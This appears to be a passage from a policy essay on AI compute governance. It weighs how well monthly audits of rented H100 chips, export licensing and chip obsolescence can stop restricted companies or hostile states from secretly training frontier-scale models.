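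A restricted company could use nominee shareholders to hide its control of a new software company that rents 2,000 H100s from a licensed operator. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could complete 10^25 operations in about five months, so a yearly audit might come too late. The monthly records would show almost at once that a company with no known products was renting 2,000 chips, and the auditor could then investigate where its money came from.

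If each monthly check had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the owner, five checks would have an 83 per cent chance of doing so. But good forgeries would probably fool the same auditor every month, so the real chance could be much lower. Ending the contract after five months wouldn't recover the trained model, which the owner could already have copied. Counting the chips, as Nvidia says it did at Megaspeed, wouldn't show who was using them.

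A hostile state that refuses inspectors gets no licence, so the authority can stop direct exports but can't monitor chips the state already has. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about a month. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few such states, but not if they have enough untracked hardware.

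Chips become obsolete quickly, which makes delays harmful to honest buyers but also weakens a hostile state that can't replace its chips. If capacity elsewhere keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the size of a fixed stock relative to that capacity will fall to about 15 per cent of its starting level in two years. Better algorithms would still let the state do more with the same chips. Denying it new ones can therefore keep it behind other countries, but may not stop it from eventually building models as capable as today's best.
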